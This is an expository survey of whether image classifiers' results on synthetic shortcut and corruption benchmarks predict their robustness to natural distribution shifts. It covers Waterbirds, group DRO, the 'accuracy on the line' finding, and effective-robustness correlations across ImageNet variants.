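# Do synthetic shortcut benchmarks predict robustness to natural distribution shift?

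## What would it mean for a synthetic shortcut test to predict real-world robustness?

Image classifiers learn to label pictures from large collections that people have already labelled. They can score well on such a collection by using a cue that has little to do with the object, such as its usual background. Researchers study this problem by building datasets with an added cue that matches the label in training but not at test time. They disagree about whether results on these datasets help predict how well a classifier will perform when real data change, partly because "predict" can mean different things.

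Waterbirds is a widely used dataset of this kind. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears half the time over water and half the time over land, so the background is useless as a guide to the type of bird.

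Sagawa and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, on Waterbirds. It classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy on test images averaged 97.3%, but was 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average stays high because it weights each combination by its share of the training data. A model that got every bird on its usual background right and every other bird wrong would still average about 95%.

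That average measures in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data that resemble the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data. The 60.0% is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst.

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the settings $\theta$ that make the average error on the $n$ training examples as small as possible,

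$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a bird from the water behind it. A mitigation method is a training procedure meant to reduce reliance on such cues. The one that Sagawa and colleagues studied, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), replaces the average over all examples with the average error of whichever group is currently worst. It needs to know which group each training image belongs to.

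The table shows their test results for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the misleading cue. The group DRO models were also trained with a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped them from fitting the training images perfectly.

| Dataset | Smallest training group | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
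|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Without the penalty, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as ERM's. A network that fits every training image has almost no training error in any group, so group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's training error, has little left to reduce.

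### What counts as a shortcut

The background in Waterbirds is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means and may stop predicting it elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the decision rule rather than the cue. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could solve this task by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. All of them do equally well on new pictures of the same kind, so ID accuracy does not show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that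 it had learned position.

A model can rely on a shortcut even when the real evidence is strong. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found this in a task built from handwritten digits, where the digit's shape fully determined the label and a simple linear rule could predict the label from it. They added a second feature, standing in for background colour, that agreed with the label only some of the time, and the classifier still used it. As they strengthened this correlation in training, accuracy fell steadily on test data where the correlation was reversed.

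Many papers call such cues "spurious", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2026, first circulated in 2024) and found only 12 that used this causal sense. The most common meaning, in 126 papers, was that the correlation does not generalise to new data. In 104 papers it meant that the cue was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful (such as gender in a hiring tool), and in 53 that a human would not use it. A paper could count in more than one category.

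A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another, and for prediction the difference between relevance and generalisation matters most. Water in the background is not part of what makes a bird a gull, but gulls do live near water, so a classifier that uses the water may still do well on most new collections of real photographs. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) defines a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. The background in Waterbirds is spurious by that definition because the dataset was built so that the correlation in the training set would not hold in the test set. Whether the background in an ordinary photo collection is spurious depends on where the next photos come from, and Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify which new data they have in mind.

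### From planted cues to found ones

A synthetic shortcut benchmark is a dataset with a deliberately planted correlation between a cue and the label, which is weakened, removed or reversed in the test data. A natural shift is a difference between training and test data that comes from how real data were collected, without editing or combining images. The datasets most common in this debate lie on a scale between the two.

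Coloured MNIST contains a deliberately planted shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even perfect digit recognition would predict the label only 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training set, 90% in another and only 10% in the test set. A network trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises average training error, scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored about 73% on both. By design, colour predicts the label better than digit shape does during training, so minimising average error favours using it.

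Waterbirds comes next, with real birds placed on real landscapes in artificial combinations. CelebA's images are unaltered. Researchers only picked a label, blond hair, and a cue, gender, that were already correlated in pictures of celebrities. Strictly, then, CelebA is not a synthetic shortcut benchmark, although papers on mitigation methods routinely use it alongside Waterbirds.

NICO++ falls between synthetic and natural tests. To build it, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) searched the web for combinations of object and context, such as a dog sitting on grass. From more than a million photographs, they kept 232,400 that two annotators had agreed on. The set covers 80 categories, each in ten contexts shared by all categories and ten of its own. The photographs are real, but the experimenter chooses which combinations go into training and which into the test, and so controls the strength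 of the shift.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets of images, text, molecules or computer code whose distribution shifts arose in actual use. In one, models are trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. In another, the training and test photos come from different wildlife cameras. For satellite images, the counterpart of worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the worst region. One model that classified land use scored 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, its worst region.

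The last group consists of test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a widely used benchmark of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

- ImageNetV2 is a repeat. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original collection process as closely as they could and gathered 10,000 new images. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.
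- ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, with control over background, rotation and viewpoint. Of its classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A holds real photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong.
- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes. ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to leave such pictures out.
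- ImageNet-Sketch consists of line drawings of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-R includes many of them.

"Natural" describes the images in these sets, not how people chose them. ImageNet-A includes only images that a classifier got wrong. Koh and colleagues included a shift in WILDS only if it substantially reduced performance, and left out several real shifts that did not. A test set of natural photographs can therefore be harder or easier than the changes a deployed model would face, or hard for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

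### Why added noise is a different test

Corruption tests are a large family of synthetic tests that do not appear on this scale, because they contain no planted shortcut. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary test images, including random noise, blur, simulated fog and heavy compression. The training data are unchanged, and every class is corrupted in the same way, so the corruption carries no information about the label that a model could have learned to exploit. A corruption test measures whether a classifier can still recognise an object when the evidence is degraded, while a planted shortcut test leaves the object visible and measures which evidence the classifier learned to use.

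The literature often groups shortcut tests with other synthetic tests. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call any shift synthetic if it involves modifying existing images to test robustness. Their experiments used corruptions, images redrawn in artistic styles, and adversarial examples (tiny changes computed to fool a model). None of these tests planted a cue in the training data. Koh and colleagues cite that work, with two others, when they warn that robustness to synthetic shifts need not transfer to real ones. Their list of synthetic shifts includes ImageNet-C, but also Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST, which do plant a cue. The warning may be right about Waterbirds, but results from tests without a planted cue do not establish that.

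Even for corruptions, the question is unsettled. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) points out that researchers use corruptions as a substitute for natural changes, partly because corrupted images are easy to produce, without knowing when the substitution works. Planted shortcuts are also appealing because the experimenter knows what the cue is and how strong it is, and can vary it while holding everything else fixed, which is not possible with found photographs.

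### Three claims about prediction

Most of the evidence on whether one test predicts another is a scatter plot with a point for each model or method, showing its synthetic score on one axis and its natural score on the other. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 for a perfect falling line to +1 for a perfect rising one, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Spearman's coefficient does the same for the ranks of the scores, so it is +1 whenever the two tests put everything in the same order, even if the points don't lie on a straight line. The conclusions that either coefficient supports depend on what the points represent.

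If the test is meant to compare models, the claim is that a classifier that scores well on it will be robust under natural shift. Testing this requires a large and varied set of classifiers with scores on both the synthetic test and naturally shifted data. A high correlation between the two scores would not be enough, because better classifiers tend to score higher on both. Recht and colleagues found that models ranked in almost the same order on ImageNetV2 as on the original test, so in-distribution (ID) accuracy is already a strong predictor and requires no extra test. A shortcut score adds no predictive information if it tracks accuracy under natural shift only because both track ID accuracy.

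Taori and colleagues give an example of why OOD accuracy should be separated from robustness. One model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy fell by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first. It is therefore more useful to compare models with equal ID accuracy, or to compare each model's OOD accuracy with the value expected from its ID accuracy. The difference between a model's actual and expected OOD accuracy is called effective robustness. To predict real-world robustness, a synthetic score has to predict something about that difference.

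Synthetic shortcut tests also face a practical obstacle that corruption tests do not. A network trained on Waterbirds outputs only two labels, so it cannot be tested on ImageNetV2. Its worst-group accuracy reflects the combination of a starting network, a training method and a particular set of doctored pictures. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly describe planted-cue datasets as a way to measure how prone an architecture and training objective are to picking up shortcuts. Anyone who wants to claim that shortcut tests predict the robustness of individual models must either assume that this proneness carries over to other training data, or skip the planted training set and test existing classifiers on pictures with altered backgrounds.

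If the points are mitigation methods, the claim is that the method that performs best on the synthetic benchmark will also perform best, or at least beat ERM, on natural data. Practitioners choosing a method want to know this, and it could be true even if individual models' scores on the synthetic benchmark were poor predictors of their scores on natural data. Testing the claim requires running the same methods on both kinds of data, with the same starting network and equally careful tuning. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compare benchmarks in this way in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using Pearson's coefficient on the worst-group accuracies of many methods. They use the term "convergent validity" for agreement between tests that are meant to measure the same thing.

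Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set and also in the validation set, which is used to choose a method's settings. They warn that tuning for worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data. People working with data they didn't construct would normally have a skewed validation set, so a method that leads on Waterbirds could lose its lead when tuned on their data.

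The remaining claim is that classifiers also make the mistake a synthetic test brings out, such as judging a bird by its background, on real data. Supporting this claim doesn't require a scatter plot, but researchers have to find a real training set in which the cue correlates with the label, show that a model trained on it uses the cue, and show that accuracy falls where the cue changes. Geirhos and colleagues describe a case that comes close to meeting all three conditions. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals it had learned from and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff place on the patient, and could guess fairly well from that because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

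One such case proves that the failure occurs outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how common the failure is or whether a benchmark would have revealed it beforehand. A planted cue is weak evidence on either point because the benchmark's designer decides how well the cue predicts the label. In Coloured MNIST, colour predicted the label correctly 80 to 90% of the time and the digit 75%, so a network that relied on colour was using the better of two predictors. We need data from real photographs to learn how often a shortcut is also the better predictor there.

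## How much does ordinary accuracy already predict?

On many natural shifts, a model's ID accuracy alone predicts its accuracy on the shifted data almost exactly.

The pattern came out of an experiment with a different purpose. Recht and colleagues rebuilt well-known test sets because researchers had been tuning models on the same test images for almost ten years, which might have inflated the scores. Besides ImageNetV2 they made CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. If tuning had inflated the scores, the latest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more. In percentages, the new accuracies lay close to these straight lines:

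$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

The best CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method without a deep network fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

Accuracy on a new test set depends heavily on which pictures the testers keep. Recht and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given class, then used their choices to build three versions of the new ImageNet test. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the most similar version but rose by 2.1 points on the version made of the pictures that workers picked most often. All the pictures had correct labels, and in every version the models still fell along a straight line when their new accuracy was plotted against their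 original accuracy.

### Rescaling the accuracies

A straight line through raw accuracies can't be right over the whole range. For example, the CIFAR-10 formula predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scored below 43% on the old test. Researchers therefore rescale both accuracies before fitting the line, usually with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$. This is the inverse of $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The probit transform takes 50% to 0, 80% to 0.84, 98% to 2.05 and 99% to 2.33, and its values grow without limit in size as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. After rescaling, a rise from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%. The logit, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, has nearly the same effect.

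In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) report linear fits to both raw and probit-scaled accuracies for 66 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2. The largest deviation from the line was 4.4 points with raw accuracies and 1 point with the probit scale. The probit scale also raised $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, from 0.988 to 0.998.

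### How far the pattern extends

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers. They found that across many models, OOD accuracy rises almost linearly with ID accuracy once both are rescaled, a pattern now known as "accuracy on the line". The table shows some of their fits.

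| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same ten classes with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
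| Wildlife photographs, starting from an ImageNet model | Other cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, starting from scratch | Other cameras | 0.536 |
| Tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from another hospital | 0.40 |

Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. On the satellite shift, the fit was just as good ($R^2$ of at least 0.98) when Miller and colleagues scored models by their accuracy in the worst region of the world. This result matters for shortcut benchmarks because worst-region accuracy is the natural-shift counterpart of worst-group accuracy, and average accuracy predicted it.

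The tissue slides are the clearest exception. On slides from the new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance in this two-class task) to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not reduce this scatter. Randomly altering the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue, raised $R^2$ to 0.77, so some of the scatter probably came from how each model used colour. Another possible cause is that the test patches came from only ten slides and resembled one another.

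A poor in-distribution (ID) test can also hide a linear relationship between ID and out-of-distribution accuracy. In an earlier version of the wildlife data, the training set and the ID test set contained photos from the same bursts. Fine-tuned models all scored high on that test, but their accuracy on photos from the other cameras varied widely.

A high $R^2$ can also mislead. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting OOD accuracy, describes a case in which a few very weak models produced a high $R^2$ although the predicted and actual rankings barely agreed. The collections behind accuracy on the line also include many weak models, so the overall fit is a poor guide to how models with similar accuracy will rank. In the ImageNet ranking by Recht and colleagues, the top model on the old test came third on the new one, and the fourth-place model, which had been 0.4 points behind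 it, came first.

### Measuring distance from the line

Taori and colleagues use the line as a baseline. They fit a function $\beta$ to 78 standard models, which are models trained on ImageNet without any special measure for robustness. For an original accuracy $x$, $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model. This gives a formula for the effective robustness of a model $f$:

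$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f))$$

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the fitted line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = 0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}) - 0.4.$$

For a model with 80% original accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)$ is 0.842. The right-hand side comes to 0.358, and $\Phi(0.358)$ is 0.640, so we expect 64.0% on the shifted data. If the model scores 68%, its effective robustness is about 4 points.

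Relative robustness compares a model with its own earlier self. If $f'$ is what becomes of model $f$ when someone applies a robustness method to it, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f).$$

Suppose the model in the example started with 84% original accuracy and 69% shifted accuracy, which is on the line, and the method changed these to 80% and 68%. Effective robustness rose from 0 to 4 points, but relative robustness is −1 point because shifted accuracy fell. The original model is better for someone who only cares about accuracy on the shifted data.

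A model can easily gain effective robustness in useless ways. Miller and colleagues point out that a model lands above the line if it sometimes ignores the image and guesses. Suppose a standard model from the invented example, with 80% original accuracy and 64% accuracy under shift, guesses on half the images in a task with 1,000 classes. Its accuracies fall to about 40% and 32%. The line predicts 26.5% under shift for a model with 40% original accuracy, so the model now has an effective robustness of 5.5 points, more than the better model described earlier.

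A useful method needs both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness, and real methods can have the first without the second. One test by Taori and colleagues takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames. In that test, models trained to resist adversarial examples averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness.

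### Why models might fall on a line

There are several accounts of why the line appears, and their assumptions matter here because a planted shortcut violates them. Recht and colleagues offer the simplest one. Every image has a difficulty, every model has a skill $s$, and a model classifies an image of difficulty $t$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-t)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the model's accuracy is

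$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{v+1}}\right).$$

On the probit scale, a model's accuracy on any test set is a linear function of its skill, so its accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. The account assumes that each image has the same difficulty for every model. A gull on grass violates this assumption because it is hard for a classifier that relies on the background but may be easy for one that doesn't. Recht and colleagues present the account as an illustration of how a linear relationship could arise, not as the true explanation.

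Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for an artificial two-class problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a round Gaussian cloud with centre $y\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. The shift moves the centre from $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. (This $\beta$ is a fixed number, not the baseline function.) Working out the two accuracies gives

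$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

Only the last term can separate two classifiers with the same original accuracy. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the classifiers fall close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

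For this to work, the direction of the shift must be unrelated to what the classifiers learned. The designer of a shortcut benchmark deliberately breaks this condition by choosing a cue that predicts the label in the training data and then changing it in the test. The last term is then large and negative for a classifier that uses the cue and close to zero for one that doesn't. A tight line doesn't prove that models avoid shortcuts, because if all of them relied on the cue equally, the term would be the same for each and would only lower the whole line.

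The Gaussian account also helps explain one of the weak fits. It assumes that a shift can increase the spread of the data but not change the shape of the distribution. Ordinary pixel noise does change the shape, because it is equally strong in every direction while the variation among photographs is not. When Miller and colleagues replaced this noise with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

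Mania and Sra start from the observation that image classifiers make similar mistakes, without assuming Gaussian data. They measure the share of images that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If models with 60% and 80% accuracy made their mistakes independently, this share would be 12%. It was below 9% for every pair of the 66 ImageNet models, and below 5% for three-quarters of the pairs.

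Models that make similar mistakes fall on a line only if, for any three of them, the shift also roughly preserves how often each mixed pattern of right and wrong answers occurs. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, these frequencies changed by less than 40% of their size plus one percentage point. Suppose three models have original accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right wherever a weaker one is. Under a shift of this size, the middle model can lie at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Mania and Sra construct three models with independent mistakes for which an equally large shift leaves the middle one 16 points off the line.

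They do not know why real models are so alike, and their conditions are enough to produce a line but may not be necessary. Still, we can infer from their argument what kind of model could leave the line. A classifier that ignored a common shortcut would be right on some images that more accurate classifiers get wrong, and a shift that made such images more frequent would lift it above the others.

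### When the line bends

Results differ on datasets with a shortcut. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets. In three of them, a cue was correlated with the label. These included Waterbirds and a set in which most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. The other three had a rare subgroup but no such correlation. A typical training set took 90% of its images from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the test set had equal numbers of both.

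When Liang and colleagues plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the points lay along a curve. Probit rescaling straightened the curve in the three datasets without a shortcut, but not in the three with one. A controlled experiment supports the view that the shortcut causes the bend. Models had to tell things that fly (birds and planes) from things on land (horses and cars), with animal or vehicle as the misleading cue. The experiment varied only the correlation between cue and label, keeping the number of training images, the size of each class and the number of vehicles fixed. The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger.

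On part of the curve, models with higher majority accuracy had lower minority accuracy, so selecting a model by ID accuracy can favor one that does worse on the balanced test. As a hypothetical example, suppose one model gets 98% of the majority and 60% of the minority right, and another gets 95% and 80%. With a 90/10 mix of majority and minority examples, the first model has higher ID accuracy (94.2% against 93.5%), but its accuracy is lower on the balanced test (79% against 87.5%).

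ID accuracy remains informative in these datasets because the points lie close to the curve, but a straight line is the wrong baseline. A model's distance from a straight line would partly reflect its position on the curve. On the cats and dogs data, models trained with group DRO and two other mitigation methods also formed a curve.

### The choice of baseline

A model's effective robustness depends on which models set the baseline. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so the choice of line determines whether they count as unusually robust. On the satellite images, both kinds followed the same line. A single line does not fit ImageNet-A, which consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger models, so Taori and colleagues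 fitted two line segments that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

The choice of ID test set can reverse a conclusion about which models are more robust. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When they measured ID accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models appeared more robust, but when they measured it on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models did. A model scores relatively poorly on an ID test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers the OOD accuracy expected of it and makes its actual OOD accuracy look better by comparison.

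Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, $x$ and $y$, at once:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y) = w_x\operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y\operatorname{logit}(y) + b.$$

Adding a second predictor, which means fitting a plane instead of a line, raised $R^2$ on ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982 for models trained on ImageNet, on the captioned collection LAION or on a mixture. Average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 6.0 points to zero for the LAION models and from 2.6 to 0.8 for the YFCC models. An extra predictor always improves a fit somewhat, but the plane also predicted accuracy better for models not used to fit it. For downloaded LAION models, the average error in predicting out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 22.6 to 2.6 points.

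The method works only when researchers know what each model was trained on, and developers often keep that private. When models have different training data, the correlation between shortcut scores and effective robustness could also change with the choice of ID test set.

### Newer tests, and what is left to predict

The strongest fits date from 2019 to 2021 and describe the classifiers of that period. Later results are mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on shifts that gradually increase in strength, still found ID and OOD accuracy correlated. Larger models lost less accuracy under shift, but their higher ID accuracy explained the advantage. Within one family of vision transformers, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36 after controlling for ID accuracy.

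*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a counterexample in data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and label changes between training and test, much as in the pneumonia scans from different hospitals. The strength of the shift predicted worst-group accuracy on OOD data, but worst-group accuracy on ID data did not. The comparison used five training runs with different random seeds, so it is weak evidence of how a varied set of models would behave. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that noisy data and irrelevant features can make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative.

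Where a line does hold, a shortcut score helps to choose between models only if it predicts their distance from the line. The way to check is to remove the effect of ID accuracy from both scores and correlate what remains, as *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does for language models tested on several OOD datasets. If $r_{SN}$ is the correlation between shortcut score and natural OOD accuracy, and $r_{SI}$ and $r_{NI}$ are their correlations with ID accuracy, the partial correlation is

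$$\frac{r_{SN} - r_{SI}\,r_{NI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SI}^2)(1-r_{NI}^2)}}.$$

A shortcut score can correlate strongly with accuracy under natural shift and still add almost nothing to what ID accuracy predicts. Suppose the correlation between the shortcut score and natural-shift accuracy were $r_{SN} = 0.90$. If ID accuracy correlated with the shortcut score at $r_{SI} = 0.92$ and with natural-shift accuracy at $r_{NI} = 0.98$, the partial correlation between the shortcut score and natural-shift accuracy, controlling for ID accuracy, would be −0.02.

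A good shortcut score could add much more to ID accuracy as a predictor on some shifts than on others. On ImageNetV2, all 66 models were within about a point of the line, which leaves almost nothing more to predict. On the tissue slides, models with the same ID accuracy differed by as much as 45 points at the new hospital, so a test that identified the better ones in advance would be very useful.

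## Does robustness to synthetic corruptions carry over to natural ImageNet variants?

Taori and colleagues made the largest attempt to find a synthetic test that predicts how far a model's accuracy under natural shift differs from what its standard ImageNet accuracy would suggest. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes carried over to natural ones weakly or not at all. Other researchers have found cases where it does carry over. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which changes they compared and how they measured robustness.

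### The comparison of 204 models

Taori and colleagues sorted their models into three groups. The 78 standard models had ordinary ImageNet training and supplied the baseline. Another 86 had some robustness intervention, such as training on adversarial examples or altered images, or a change to the network's design. A further 30 had far more training data, for instance a billion Instagram pictures or Google's private collection of 300 million. (The published counts add up to 194, not 204.)

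The synthetic tests included adversarial examples and 20 types of corruption, most of them in two software versions. Three of the seven natural tests were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Two more used single frames from videos, one set from ImageNet's video collection and one from YouTube. The last two used the same videos but counted a model as correct only if it also got up to 20 similar neighbouring frames right.

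Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness, its distance above the baseline, on the synthetic and natural tests. They then correlated the synthetic and natural results, leaving out the standard models, which define the baseline. Robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with average robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial examples.

One ResNet-50 illustrates the near-zero coefficient. It was trained with AugMix, which blends several simple edits of each picture, and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through an image-processing network with altered weights. It scored 58.3% on corrupted images, against 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its effective robustness was 14.2 points on ImageNet-C but −0.08 points on ImageNetV2.

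Extra training data was the main exception, though a modest one. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes lay 2.1 points above the ImageNetV2 line, and several networks trained on Instagram images lay about 1.5 points above it. But a network trained on Google's 300 million images lay 0.23 points below it. In the best case, extra data reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. The number of images alone doesn't seem to explain these gains. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on fractions of ImageNet, from 1/2 to 1/32, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

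### One synthetic shift at a time

An average over many corruptions could hide a single one that predicts natural robustness well. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for "a more granular analysis" of whether particular synthetic shifts correlate with natural ones. The paper's published appendix reports a correlation coefficient for every pairing of a synthetic shift with a natural one. The table gives the highest and lowest coefficients for each natural test.

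| Natural test | Highest coefficient | Lowest coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.56 (brightness) | −0.06 (impulse noise) |
| ObjectNet | 0.48 (brightness) | −0.23 (adversarial examples) |
| ImageNet video, single frames | 0.67 (Gaussian blur) | −0.04 (fog) |
| YouTube video, single frames | 0.57 (Gaussian blur) | −0.07 (fog) |
| ImageNet video, neighbouring frames | 0.84 (adversarial examples) | −0.64 (fog) |
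| YouTube video, neighbouring frames | 0.70 (adversarial examples) | −0.60 (fog) |
| ImageNet-A | 0.16 (brightness) | −0.33 (adversarial examples) |

Taori and colleagues conclude that no synthetic shift correlates highly with all the natural ones. Brightness, the best predictor for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.15 with the neighbouring-frame tests. Adversarial examples were the best predictor for those tests but had no predictive value for ImageNetV2.

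The two extreme coefficients, 0.84 and −0.64, come from the same natural test and probably reflect the same models. Networks trained on adversarial examples tend to have high effective robustness across neighbouring video frames, but they do badly in simulated fog. Hendrycks and colleagues found that such training raised a ResNet-50's fog error from 66 to 118, on a scale where AlexNet, an early network, scores 100. The negative coefficient therefore needn't mean that resisting fog makes a model worse at video.

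The coefficients also depend on software details. For Gaussian blur and ObjectNet, the coefficient was 0.40 with the published ImageNet-C files and −0.07 when Taori and colleagues blurred the images in memory. The published files are JPEGs, and compression can lower accuracy, so a test labelled "blur" may partly measure the effect of compression.

Even a high coefficient would not show that training against a corruption helps on natural data. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when the saturation of the test images changed, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 12. Across video frames, the specially trained model lost 18 points and the ordinary one lost 19.

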